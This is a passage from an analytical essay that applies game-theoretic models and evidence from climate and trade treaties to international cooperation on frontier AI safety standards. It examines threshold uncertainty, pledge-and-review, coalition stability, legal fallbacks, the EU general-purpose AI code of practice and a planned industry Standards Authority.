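| Size of the loss | 149 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold | 166 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation, but uncertainty about the threshold caused it to collapse. Of the 20 groups that did not know the threshold, 16 contributed too little to have any chance of reaching it. The other four had at best a 20 per cent chance, and none of them reached it.

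The students' incentives explain the difference. Suppose the threshold is known to be 150 chips and each of ten students plans to give 15. A student who keeps those chips saves €6 but loses €15 when the group falls short, so everybody has a selfish reason to contribute. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip above 100 reduces the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. Giving that chip costs a student €1 and returns only €0.20 to them (€0.15 from the lower risk plus the usual €0.05), although it is worth €2 to the whole group, so the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

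When students knew the threshold, 98 per cent gave at least as much as they had pledged, but when it was uncertain, most gave less than they had pledged, even though they had proposed higher targets for the group. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that later experiments produced the same pattern, and that people still cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none.

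Nobody knows at what level of capability an AI system would become uncontrollable, so the experiment is discouraging for AI standards. It also exposes a weakness in Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which both companies see the threshold and can pace exactly along it. Negotiators can write a number into a text, such as the 10²⁶ operations that several governments use, but this does not recreate the experiment's known threshold, because a developer that slightly exceeds the number does not expect a disaster to follow. The parties would have to attach their own consequence to exceeding it.

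The comparison is limited, however, because the students had equal resources, played for a few euros and could not retaliate in a later round. Developers meet repeatedly and can learn from near misses, which may help them. But they also earn large profits from the risky activity, and a single reckless developer might be enough to cause a disaster, whereas the students' outcome depended on their total contributions. The experiment's main lesson probably still applies, because a party has little incentive to make a sacrifice for safety if that sacrifice is unlikely to decide the outcome.

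Barrett and Dannenberg recommend changing the incentives instead of relying on fear. Their example is the Montreal Protocol, whose members restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Once enough countries had joined, each of the others did better by joining too. Downs and colleagues were less impressed by the protocol, since most of the emission cuts came before countries ratified it. The trade restrictions could still have helped bring in reluctant countries, even if the first cuts were easy for the countries that made them.

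### Whether public review keeps promises honest

The Paris climate agreement of 2015 takes another approach, in which each country sets its own pledge and the others then review its progress. Company commitments on AI have so far followed the first half of this method. Under the Seoul commitments of 2024, each developer sets its own risk thresholds.

In *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (2016), Barrett and Dannenberg tested what review adds. They put 195 students into groups of five and gave each 20 chips. The threshold was again uncertain, this time between 50 and 100 chips, and each student would lose €20 if the group missed it. The students chose a target, made pledges and then contributed in two stages. Some groups had no review. In the others, members graded each other on a German school scale from 1 (very good) to 6, either before contributing,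 between the two stages or at the end. The grades did not affect earnings.

Review raised the groups' targets and pledges more than it raised their contributions. Grading before or during the contributions had no statistically significant effect on how much students gave. Groups that expected grades at the end contributed 19 per cent more than groups without review, which lowered the average chance of disaster from 84 to 62 per cent. That difference in contributions was of only borderline statistical significance, and there were just nine or ten groups of each type. In all four versions of the experiment, groups on average contributed less than they pledged and pledged less than their target.

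The students' grading was fairly sensible. Before anyone had contributed, they gave high grades for high pledges. Once they could see contributions, they based their grades on those, and at the end they marked down people who had promised a lot and given little. They also gave themselves higher grades than their peers gave them, which is a reason not to let companies assess their own compliance.

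Reviews of AI companies could have more effect than the students' grades did, because an investor or a regulator might act on a bad review. But a review before a summit would mostly encourage impressive promises. If governments want to influence conduct, the experiment gives modest support for reviewing what developers have done and telling them in advance that the results will be public.

### Promises that depend on what others do

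A party may refuse a strict commitment because it fears being the only one to keep it, or because it may want a way out if circumstances change. Downs uses the second concern to explain the weak penalties in GATT, the trade agreement that preceded the World Trade Organization. Governments wanted free trade most of the time but expected to need occasional protection, for instance in a severe recession. They could not define those occasions in advance and feared that rivals would abuse a general exception. So they settled for penalties that discouraged frequent violations but allowed a government to break the rules when it badly needed to.

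A conditional commitment deals with both fears more openly. Company D could promise to pause development if Company E also pauses. In the repeated game, an unconditional promise from Company D would let Company E break the standard and collect 5 in every period. If Company D makes its promise conditional and can see what Company E does before acting, Company E must choose between pausing for 3 and continuing for 1. Company D would still be tempted to continue once Company E has paused, so it needs a reason to care about later periods.

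If two companies each promise to pause only after the other does, both can keep their promises without either pausing. They can avoid this by setting a date on which both must act, or a number of signatures at which the promise takes effect.

Exceptions can weaken a commitment. Suppose a developer promises to pause a dangerous project unless a competitor is close behind. When several companies are nearly level, each can use the exception, and nobody pauses. The promise then binds only a company with a comfortable lead, which risks least by waiting. In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader may have good reason to slow down, but only if it expects its rival to slow down after catching up. In the highest range, it gains from slowing down for a while whatever its rival does. If the developer interprets the exception for itself, the exception is hard to distinguish from a hedge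 such as "where appropriate". The promise would be stronger if an outside body decided how close the competitor was.

Companies can promise transparency without conditions more easily than a pause, because a company gives up less by being the only one to allow inspection than by being the only one to pause. Amodei's offer to give outside evaluators access, for example, did not depend on his competitors. Such evaluators could check whether the conditions for a joint pause had been met. For that to work, the companies would have to let evaluators share their findings with competitors or governments, since a rival cannot respond to a breach that the evaluator must keep secret.

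## Whether to include everyone or start with a smaller group

State A accepts no standard above 3, so the five parties in the example cannot agree on a higher one. If the other four go ahead without it, they can agree on anything up to 5, the most that Company D accepts. But State A then has no duties, and a developer that dislikes the standard can move there.

The table shows what happens as the group leaves out one reluctant party after another, if outsiders stay at the fallback of 1 and members adopt the strictest standard they can all accept. In the last row, that standard is State C's ideal of 8, because neither remaining member wants a stricter one.

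| Members | Standard | Sum of the five parties' levels | Lowest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 3 | 15 | 3 |
| Without State A | 5 | 21 | 1 |
| Without State A and Company D | 7 | 23 | 1 |
| Company E and State C only | 8 | 19 | 1 |

The group of three does best if joint safety is the sum of everyone's efforts, as it roughly is for published research. But leaving anyone out makes things worse if safety depends on the weakest link, as it may for protection against theft.

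### The trade-off between breadth and depth

An agreement's breadth is the number of parties it covers. Many political scientists believe that broader agreements are shallower, because reluctant members accept only weak obligations. Downs and colleagues, for example, argued that agreements that start small and grow tend to become deeper than those that start large.

Gilligan (2004) pointed out in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* that this argument assumes every member must accept the same standard. If eleven states vote on a single pollution limit, they will choose the one that the sixth-cleanest state prefers. If only the five cleanest vote, they will choose the limit that the third-cleanest prefers, which is stricter. But many treaties let members pollute at different levels.

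In Gilligan's model, one state proposes a treaty that lists the states it invites and what each must do. If any invited state refuses, no treaty forms in that round, and another state may make the next proposal. Each member must also be better off complying than cheating and having the others pollute freely for a while as punishment. In one example, four states would each emit 1 unit of pollution without a treaty, and a fifth would emit 2.

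| | Proposer | Each of the three other low emitters | Fifth state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Treaty without the fifth state | 0.47 | 0.33 | 2 | 3.47 |
| Treaty with all five | 0.51 | 0.11 | 1.34 | 2.18 |

Including the fifth state lets the proposer ask most of the others for larger cuts, because they benefit from the fifth state's cuts.

However, the fifth state would prefer to stay out and benefit from the others' cuts without making its own. It signs only because the model requires every invited state to agree, so refusing would leave everyone without a treaty in that round. The United States faced no such threat over the Paris Declaration, which other governments signed without it.

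Giving the five parties different obligations could still help. If State A cared only about its own duties, it might accept 3 while the others accepted 5. The sum would be 23, as high as in the group of three, and nobody would fall below 3. But Company D might then demand the same leniency, and developers would still have some reason to move to State A. Tailoring obligations also takes time. According to Thompson and Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, a single treaty wastes incentives by offering the same terms to states with different costs, while separate deals require many more negotiations.

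The evidence from real agreements is mixed. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that the trade-off exists when a large group of states first negotiates a trade agreement, but they don't expect it in follow-up agreements. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, think the usual claim of a trade-off is too simple because depth has several dimensions. A treaty might have very specific rules but weak enforcement, and states may react differently to each feature.

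### Why large groups fall apart

A group of willing parties can also shrink, because a member that leaves keeps most of the benefit of the others' efforts. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, the economist Scott Barrett (1994) concluded that treaties can do little when many countries share a resource and no third party can enforce the terms.

In models of this kind, a group is internally stable if no member would gain by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining.

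Suppose that each unit of safety effort is worth 1 to every party, and that an effort of x places a burden of x²/2 on the party making it. A party acting alone stops at an effort of 1, because the burden of any further effort would exceed its own benefit. A group counts the benefit to all its members, so each member of a group of three makes an effort of 3. The table gives the results for five identical parties.

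| Size of group | Effort per member | Total effort of all five | Payoff to a member | Payoff to an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No group | – | 5 | – | 4.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 11 | 6.5 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 17 | 9 | 16.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 12.5 | – |

All five would get 12.5 by cooperating fully, but one of them could get 16.5 by leaving while the other four carried on. A member of a group of four would also gain by leaving. In a group of three, a member gets 6.5 whether it stays or goes, so three is the largest group that can last. For a group of k members:

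gain from leaving = (k − 1) × (k − 3) ÷ 2

This formula does not depend on the total number of parties. With 100 parties, a stable group of three would raise total effort from 100 to 106, while full cooperation would raise it to 10,000.

A larger group can last if it requires less of its members. Suppose five members agree to only half the extra effort that would be best for them jointly, so that each makes an effort of 3 instead of 5 and gets a payoff of 10.5. If one leaves, the other four cut their efforts to 2.5, and the one that left still gets 10.5. The shallow group of five is stable because no member gains by leaving, and its total effort is 15, compared with 11 when three parties cooperate deeply. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* similarly finds, in a model where membership changes over time, that broad, shallow and short-lived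 agreements are better for the parties than narrow, deep and long-lived ones.

Members gain less by leaving a group that asks less of them, so large groups tend to form where cooperation adds least to what the parties would have done alone. Differences between countries can have a similar effect. In its review of earlier models, *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) mentions a finding that large stable groups have to include countries that benefit a lot from emissions and suffer little from pollution. Those countries contribute little to the common effort. The AI equivalent would be a safety treaty whose members mostly had no frontier developers.

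These results depend on several assumptions: the parties can form only one group, they can leave it without penalty, outsiders get the full benefit, and a party that leaves expects the others to stay. The type of problem also matters. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, found that full cooperation could fail with as few as three countries on some problems but hold among 200 on others. AI may be one of the harder problems, because a developer outside the group benefits from the others' caution and can also take their customers.

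Researchers have recently relaxed some of the assumptions. Grabisch and colleagues model countries that join or leave one at a time, and find that a cost of leaving can make the stable group larger. In *Does the grand coalition form?*, Heitzig (2026) allows several groups to exist at once and to sign wider agreements with each other. If a smaller agreement ends, any wider one built on it ends too. Heitzig proves that an agreement covering everybody lasts once the parties reach it, because anyone who would gain by ending it would not have signed.

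Reaching such an agreement is less certain. Heitzig proves that the parties will reach one if there are only three of them, if they care little enough about the future, or if their disagreement over how to divide the gains is smaller than the benefit each expects from cooperation. In other cases, it is not known whether groups might form and dissolve forever. The model also assumes that parties can make unlimited payments to each other. Heitzig's work still gives some support to forming regional AI agreements first and linking them later, particularly if the first agreements don't give their members advantages that they would lose in a wider one.

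### Three ways to enlarge a group

A minimum-participation clause keeps a treaty from taking effect until enough parties have ratified it. If the treaty in the last table required all five parties, a party that refused would get 4.5 instead of 16.5, so everyone would sign. But the threat to abandon the treaty may not be credible. After a refusal, the other four would each get 9 by going ahead and 4.5 by giving up, so they would have good reason to drop the clause.

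The entry-into-force clause also has to count the right ratifications. The Council of Europe's AI convention, for example, can enter into force without any country that leads in AI. A treaty on frontier models could instead require ratification by the countries that host most of the leading developers. That would give the United States, and perhaps China, a veto over whether the treaty took effect.

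Trade measures make staying outside less attractive. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), William Nordhaus proposed a club whose members would agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. In his simulations, no group that cut emissions substantially was stable without penalties, but fairly small tariffs could sustain a large one. In the five-party table, a penalty slightly above 4 would be enough to keep all five in the group.

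Tariffs also hurt the countries that impose them, so outsiders may doubt that members will carry out the threat. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that trade restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy. For AI, the most useful sanctions would probably be denying outsiders advanced chips, model access or customers. The United States could withhold chips and model access more easily than most countries that want a joint safety standard.

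Finally, members can pay a reluctant party to join. When a fifth party joins, the four existing members gain 3.5 each, or 14 in total, which is more than enough to cover the 4 that the fifth loses by joining. But if all five demand 16.5, the payoff of a single outsider, they need 82.5 in total, and full cooperation produces only 62.5. Payments therefore work best when some parties are already committed to staying.

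### Why the Montreal Protocol succeeded

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 used all three methods to protect the ozone layer. To take effect, it had to be ratified by 11 parties that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it covered. According to Gilligan, it took effect in 1989 with 29 states and the European Community, which together consumed 82 per cent of the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs).

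As membership grew, the restrictions on trade with outsiders left them fewer places to buy from and sell to, which made staying out more costly. Developing countries with low consumption got ten extra years to comply. In 1990 the parties also agreed on the fund described earlier, and China and India joined over the next two years. Every member of the United Nations has since ratified the protocol.

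The protocol also had advantages that its drafters did not create, and AI lacks most of them.

| What helped with ozone | The situation with frontier AI |
|---|---|
| The United States, a leading producer, wanted international limits | The United States leads in AI but rejects global controls |
| Large chemical companies expected to sell substitutes for CFCs | Developers may have to delay a product without having another one to sell |
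| Governments could measure production and trade in tonnes | Governments have no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is |
| Customs officers could stop the chemicals at borders | Anyone can copy a model's published weights over the internet |
| Members could stop buying CFCs from outsiders at little cost | Countries that cut off American suppliers would lose many of the best models and chips |

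The first difference is probably the most important. American officials expected cuts in CFCs to benefit their own country even if others did less, so the other parties did not have to push the United States to join. The closest AI equivalent would be a discovery that convinced the American government that models from its own developers endangered the country.

One useful similarity between AI and CFCs is that only a few companies make the most advanced products. Customs officers can also count chips, though not models. A treaty could therefore restrict chip sales to non-members, but only if the countries that design and make the chips agreed.

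### What the great powers' interests predict

In *All Politics Is Global* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Drezner argues that the governments with the largest markets largely determine how countries regulate the world economy. He calls these governments great powers, and then counted the United States and the European Union among them. In his theory, the kind of standard that results depends on whether the great powers agree with each other, and on whether their interests conflict with those of other actors, such as smaller states and campaign groups.

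| | Little conflict with other actors | Serious conflict with other actors |
|---|---|---|
| **Great powers agree** | Harmonised standards | Club standards |
| **Great powers disagree** | Rival standards | Sham standards |

With harmonised standards, nearly everyone adopts the same rules. With club standards, the great powers write the rules in a small body and then press others to follow them, as they did with money laundering. With rival standards, each great power recruits allies for its own rules, as the United States and the EU did over genetically modified food. Sham standards exist on paper, but nobody monitors or enforces them.

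The theory is easier to apply to the past than to the present, because governments don't always reveal what they want. It also treats market size as the main source of power. In AI, control of chips and models matters too, and the United States and China have more of both than the EU does. China's market is now so large that leaving it off the list of great powers would be hard to justify.

### Where current efforts fit

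Government AI safety institutes formed an international network that first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members included the United States, the EU, Japan and Kenya, and they have run joint tests of AI models. Their joint testing looks like an early harmonised standard for a narrow technical subject, since the United States and the EU both want reliable measurements and few smaller states object.

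However, China was not among the founders. If it counts as a great power, the network looks more like a club, although its members do not press outsiders to adopt their methods. The institutes also compare test results without requiring any developer to pass a test, so they may not have produced a standard in the full sense.

On 15 November 2026, the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains. The text reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) lists the partners as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Some reports counted only nine signatories in total. NDTV's *Amid Nvidia Row, India Joins US Push To Secure AI Supply Chains*, for example, leaves out Singapore.

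The signatories agreed to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure from theft, disruption and hostile control. All belong to Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on technology supply chains. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry said in response that it opposed closed and exclusive groupings. In Drezner's terms, the United States is recruiting allies, which suggests a rival standard.

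But the declaration sets no safety requirement for AI models. It defines what the signatories want to protect and proposes five working groups, one of them on security and resilience. It therefore more clearly creates a rival bloc than a rival safety standard. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates also signed the September Call for mandatory testing, so joining the American group has not stopped them from supporting joint safety rules elsewhere.

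The declaration contains no enforcement provisions, so a sceptic could call it a sham. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean considers the initiative promising but notes that critics find the wider partnership non-binding and unfocused. The working groups could prove these critics wrong. According to Mint's *India joins US-led pact to safeguard AI supply chains from China*, the signatories plan a joint list of technologies that need more protection, which would make their commitment more precise.

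The partnership's growth also fits the trade-off between breadth and depth. Bean reports that 35 economies signed a statement on AI opportunity in June 2026, while only ten signed the declaration on protecting technology in November. But the texts cover different subjects, and Mint reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the declaration a week later.

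In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, likely to be based in Shanghai. Drezner's theory would predict both this proposal and China's search for support in the Global South from a great power that expected to lose an argument in bodies where the United States and its allies were stronger.

However, China's stated aim is a single system open to everyone, and its computing threshold for frontier models is close to those of other countries. The disagreement may therefore be more about who writes the rules than what they require. If so, a common technical standard is still possible, although each government might insist on adopting it through its own preferred organisation.

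**The US-China dialogue.** In September 2026 President Trump and President Xi agreed to create a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House said the dialogue was "to exchange views on risks and benefits" (*Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, The Korea Times, 2026). American officials later added plans to share testing methods (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026).

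After the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). If the dialogue produces rules that the two governments expect others to follow, it could be the start of a club standard.

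There are good reasons to doubt this. VOA reported on 16 November that the incident channel was not yet operational and that communication had relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. Bessent's summary leaves open what counts as a "major" operation and how either side would check the other's conduct. The agreement could therefore be a sham standard. But a reliable incident channel would be useful even without a common standard, because it could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack.

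The two governments' broader interests also still differ widely. In September Trump said the United States was at least a year ahead and that he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In November the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting. But Trump also said both leaders wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

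### Whether the leading powers can be left out

A group without the United States and China can still train inspectors, share incident reports and develop tests for others to adopt later. Companies can join even when their governments do not, as Microsoft did in Paris.

But such a group cannot decide how American or Chinese laboratories train their models. If one reckless developer in either country could cause a global disaster, the group's strict rules at home would not prevent it. Those rules might even increase the danger if they slowed the group's own careful developers and less careful ones took their customers. So the early work can start without the leading powers, but a standard meant to limit the most dangerous models everywhere has to include them.

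One way around this may be to regulate what foreign companies sell. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the EU's ability to do this the Brussels effect. She argues that a large market can export its rules when it has capable regulators and strict standards, when companies cannot avoid the rules by moving elsewhere, and when making a separate product for each market is impractical. Other governments may later copy the rules into their own laws.

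Suppose a developer earns 30 a year in Europe and complying with a European testing rule there costs 10. Extending the tests worldwide would cost another 15, while maintaining a separate European version would cost another 20. The developer makes 5 by applying the rule everywhere, nothing by running two versions and nothing by leaving Europe. If a separate version cost only 5, the developer would make 15 by keeping the strict tests for Europe. If compliance cost more than 30, it would leave the European market.

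Tests of a general-purpose model's dangerous abilities are fairly hard to confine to one market, because the same trained model may serve customers everywhere. Rules on labels or forbidden uses are much easier to apply only in Europe. Developers can also delay or withhold a model's release in Europe. Meta withheld some of its models from the EU in 2024 because of uncertainty about European rules.

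The American government may resist as well. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies. Such tariffs would reverse Nordhaus's remedy, because a powerful outsider would be punishing members for their standard.

Market access also gives the EU little influence over models that a company uses only internally. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for instance, were not on sale in the EU. If developers come to earn more from using their best models than from selling access to them, the EU will lose much of its leverage over the systems that worry it most.

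## How a legal fallback changes what companies accept

Companies can block a strict standard when they lose little by refusing it. In the five-party example, failed talks leave everyone at the fallback of 1, which is close to what the most reluctant parties want. A legislature can change the fallback by preparing a law that will apply if the companies do not agree among themselves.

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf described negotiations of this kind as taking place "in the shadow of hierarchy". The parties bargain freely, but they know the state can impose a decision if they fail to agree. Adrienne Héritier and Sandra Eckert applied the idea to business in a 2008 study of self-regulation in the European plastics and paper industries. On this view, companies regulate themselves partly to avoid legislation.

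### Bargaining under the threat of a law

Suppose Companies D and E, whose ideal points are 3 and 6, negotiate alone. With a fallback of 1, they can agree on any standard from 1 to 5, the most that Company D accepts. Both prefer 3 to anything lower, so they bargain over the range from 3 to 5.

Now suppose the legislature will impose a standard of 7 if the talks fail. That is four steps from Company D's ideal point, so D accepts anything below 7. It is only one step from Company E's, so E accepts nothing below 5. They can agree only between 5 and 7, and both prefer 6 to anything higher, so they negotiate over the range from 5 to 6. The least strict standard they might adopt is now 5, which was the strictest they could have adopted before.

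The threat of a law changes the outcome mainly by changing what Company E will accept. When the fallback was 1, Company D could hold out for a lax standard because it had less to lose if talks failed. With a fallback of 7, Company E has less to lose, and it would rather be bound by the law than sign a standard of 4.

A harsher threat can therefore produce a weaker agreement.

| Standard imposed if talks fail | Lowest that Company E accepts | Range in which they bargain |
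|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | 5 to 6 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 to 6 |
| 9 | 3 | 3 to 6 |

If the law would impose a standard with a strictness of 9, Company E fears it too and will accept a 3 to avoid it. The legislature does best by threatening a standard only slightly stricter than the one the more willing company wants. A legislature that prefers a 7 may still accept a weaker standard, because passing a law takes time and the companies know more about testing their own models.

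### What the threat depends on

The companies have to believe that the law will come. Suppose they think the law might impose a 7, and that otherwise the fallback will stay at 1. If each company weighs the two outcomes by their probability, the limits change as follows.

| Chance of an imposed 7 | Lowest that Company E accepts | Highest that Company D accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 5 |
| 25% | 2 | 5.5 |
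| 50% | 3 | 6 |
| 75% | 4 | 6.5 |
| 100% | 5 | 7 |

If companies see a 50 per cent chance that the legal fallback will be used, Company D may have to accept a standard as strict as 6, but it could also still get its laxer ideal of 3.

Companies can also spend money to make a legal fallback less likely. Chatham House, a British research institute, says the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than half in the four years to 2025, reaching a reported $175 million. It adds that France and Germany lobbied successfully to weaken the AI Act's requirements for the most general models because they worried about competitiveness. In the United States, companies learned that a planned regulator might never appear when the White House order stalled in August 2026.

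The regulator also has to be competent. If it could not tell good tests from bad ones, a legal standard of 7 might amount to a 4 in practice. Company D would then reject anything stricter than 4 and Company E would reject anything laxer, so neither would have a reason to negotiate. Chatham House argues that most agencies lack the computing power and specialists to evaluate frontier models independently, and rely on what developers choose to report or show them. The EU allocated €1 billion to implement and enforce the whole AI Act. Britain gave its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, £100 million for its first two years.

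Companies may fear even an incompetent regulator if they expect it to write expensive rules that miss the real dangers. They might offer a sensible standard to avoid a clumsy one. But their aim would be to reduce their own burden, and the standard they offered might not be any safer.

Finally, companies must stand to lose a lot by leaving the market. Suppose Company D would lose as much by leaving as it would under a standard 1.5 steps from its ideal point. It would leave rather than accept a standard above 4.5, while Company E would refuse anything below 5. The talks would fail, and the legislature would have its strict rule but lose one of the products it wanted to regulate. Governments that depend on foreign models may fear this outcome more than the developer does, and Chatham House thinks such fears have made middle powers less keen on strict governance.

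### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2025. The duties are broad, so a code of practice explains how a company can meet them. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, describes the code as a voluntary tool, published on 10 July 2025, which the Commission and a board of member states' representatives later confirmed as adequate.

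Companies commented on the text but did not control it. Thirteen independent experts, chosen by the European Commission's AI Office, led the drafting. According to the Commission, they held three rounds of consultation and drew on more than 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops. The Commission's press release, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), lists developers, academics, AI safety experts, copyright holders and civil society groups among the participants.

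The Act provided two fallbacks. If the experts had failed to finish an adequate code by August 2025, the Act would have allowed the Commission to write common rules itself and impose them on the whole industry. Once the code existed, a company that refused to sign it faced a milder alternative. It still had to meet the Act's duties and show in some other way that it was doing so.

The drafters wanted companies to sign, which gave companies some influence over the wording, and the text became weaker in places. The third draft, of March 2025, moved several risks to fundamental rights and democracy from the list that developers had to assess to one they could consider. Members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act objected. The final code requires developers to look for such risks through a set procedure, but it names only four that they must always assess: weapons of mass destruction,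 cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The GCSP piece found that nearly the same four dangers worry governments across political systems. The final code also dropped a measure in the third draft under which developers would have made reasonable efforts to check the copyright status of datasets they got from others.

On other subjects, the code is far more precise than the law behind it. The Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code gives a developer two days to report after learning that its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious security breach such as the theft of a model's weights, and ten days for a death.

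The code is similarly exact about outside evaluation. Developers of the most advanced models must have independent evaluators test those models, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of an adequate search. A company claiming either exception would have to point to particular facts.

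### Who signed, and what they gained

The Commission rewards companies that sign the code with an easier relationship. According to its *General FAQ*, it focuses enforcement on whether they follow the code, and it trusts them more because they have been open about their methods. A company may opt out of a chapter, but it then loses the code's benefits for that subject. The law firm Bristows says that the Commission may treat a signature as a reason to reduce a fine, and that companies outside the code are expected to report their compliance measures to the AI Office.

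About 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU's AI code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha (Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025)). Anthropic signed too. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show by other means that it meets the AI Act's duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the first list.

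The theory would predict Meta's refusal if the company disliked the code more than it feared closer scrutiny. xAI's choice suggests that safety requirements are not always what developers object to most.

Microsoft and Mistral signed both the EU code and the Paris Declaration, which allows a rough test of the "shadow of hierarchy" theory. The Paris Declaration had no legal fallback, and in it they supported outside evaluation only with several hedges. Under the EU code, they accepted a duty with defined exceptions. This difference fits the theory, but it could also come from how the two texts were written. Independent experts wrote the code, and companies could only accept or reject each chapter, whereas the Paris text had to suit both governments and companies.

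In Britain, the AI Security Institute says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is not seeking to mandate requirements for developers, though it hopes good practice will later inform formal standards. The Dumfries House Principles, which companies accepted without any threat of legislation, are general even for 2026. They state that prudence at the frontier is common sense and that AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design. Nvidia helped develop them, although its chief executive opposes new regulation. Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports that the principles are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system, so they may be vague because of their purpose as well as the lack of a legal threat.

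### What the Commission can do now

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or remove it from the European market. Models on sale before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to *European Commission Publishes GPAI Code of Practice*.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, according to an article on Mondaq, a legal news service. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, that is up to €600 million, or about 11 days' revenue. A developer that expected to gain more than that by releasing a model early might risk the fine, so the power to take a model off the market is probably the stronger threat.

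CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, expects these to intensify after August 2026, and plans to reserve formal powers for cases where voluntary compliance falls short. This resembles the managerial approach to compliance, except that the regulator can also punish. It may work well with a company that has misunderstood a duty, but outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a private discussion has changed a developer's conduct or only postponed a penalty.

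Chatham House calls the code highly contested, non-binding and vulnerable to geopolitical pressure. Since the Act applies with or without the code, political pressure could do more damage by weakening enforcement than by weakening the code. If the American government threatened tariffs over a fine, the Commission might delay the fine even with the Act unchanged, and companies would then take the threat of fines less seriously.

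### A self-regulator without a supervisor

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI with no such law behind it. The idea began with a proposal Demis Hassabis made in July 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). He wanted an American-led body that would examine frontier models before release and could slow the industry down if necessary. The Straits Times reported that industry would provide most of the funding because the body would need expert staff and a lot of computing power.

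His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. By law, nearly every firm that sells securities to the public must join FINRA. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its decisions.

| | FINRA | Planned Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|
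| Government supervisor | The SEC | None |
| Membership | Compulsory for most brokerage firms | Undecided |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Not yet set out |
| Main work | Rules, inspections and discipline | Standards for testing, incident reports and auditors |

The companies have agreed on the Authority's functions in outline. According to 李, it would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, certify auditors, and specify how developers should carry out their existing voluntary promises. The working group has not decided whether the Authority should also run tests itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some members of the group think it has too few resources for the growing number of tests that frontier models need. Nobody has settled how the two bodies would divide the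 work.

The most important difference from FINRA is that a developer could leave the Authority and go on selling its models, whereas a broker that FINRA expels can no longer sell securities to the public. Since leaving would return a founder to roughly the status quo, the Authority's rules can be only as strict as the most reluctant founder accepts. Large customers or insurers could make leaving less attractive by requiring the Authority's certificate, and so could a future law. The companies may already be writing their rules with such a law in mind, since the White House asked them to agree before the government became more involved.

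Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to be among the first whose models the Authority assesses. 李 reports that the Authority's standards might apply to them later if their models crossed a capability threshold that the Authority would define. But a private body cannot impose its rules on an unwilling competitor. The willing companies would also decide which rivals' models counted as dangerous, and some people in the industry fear that the Authority will become a barrier to entry. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety.

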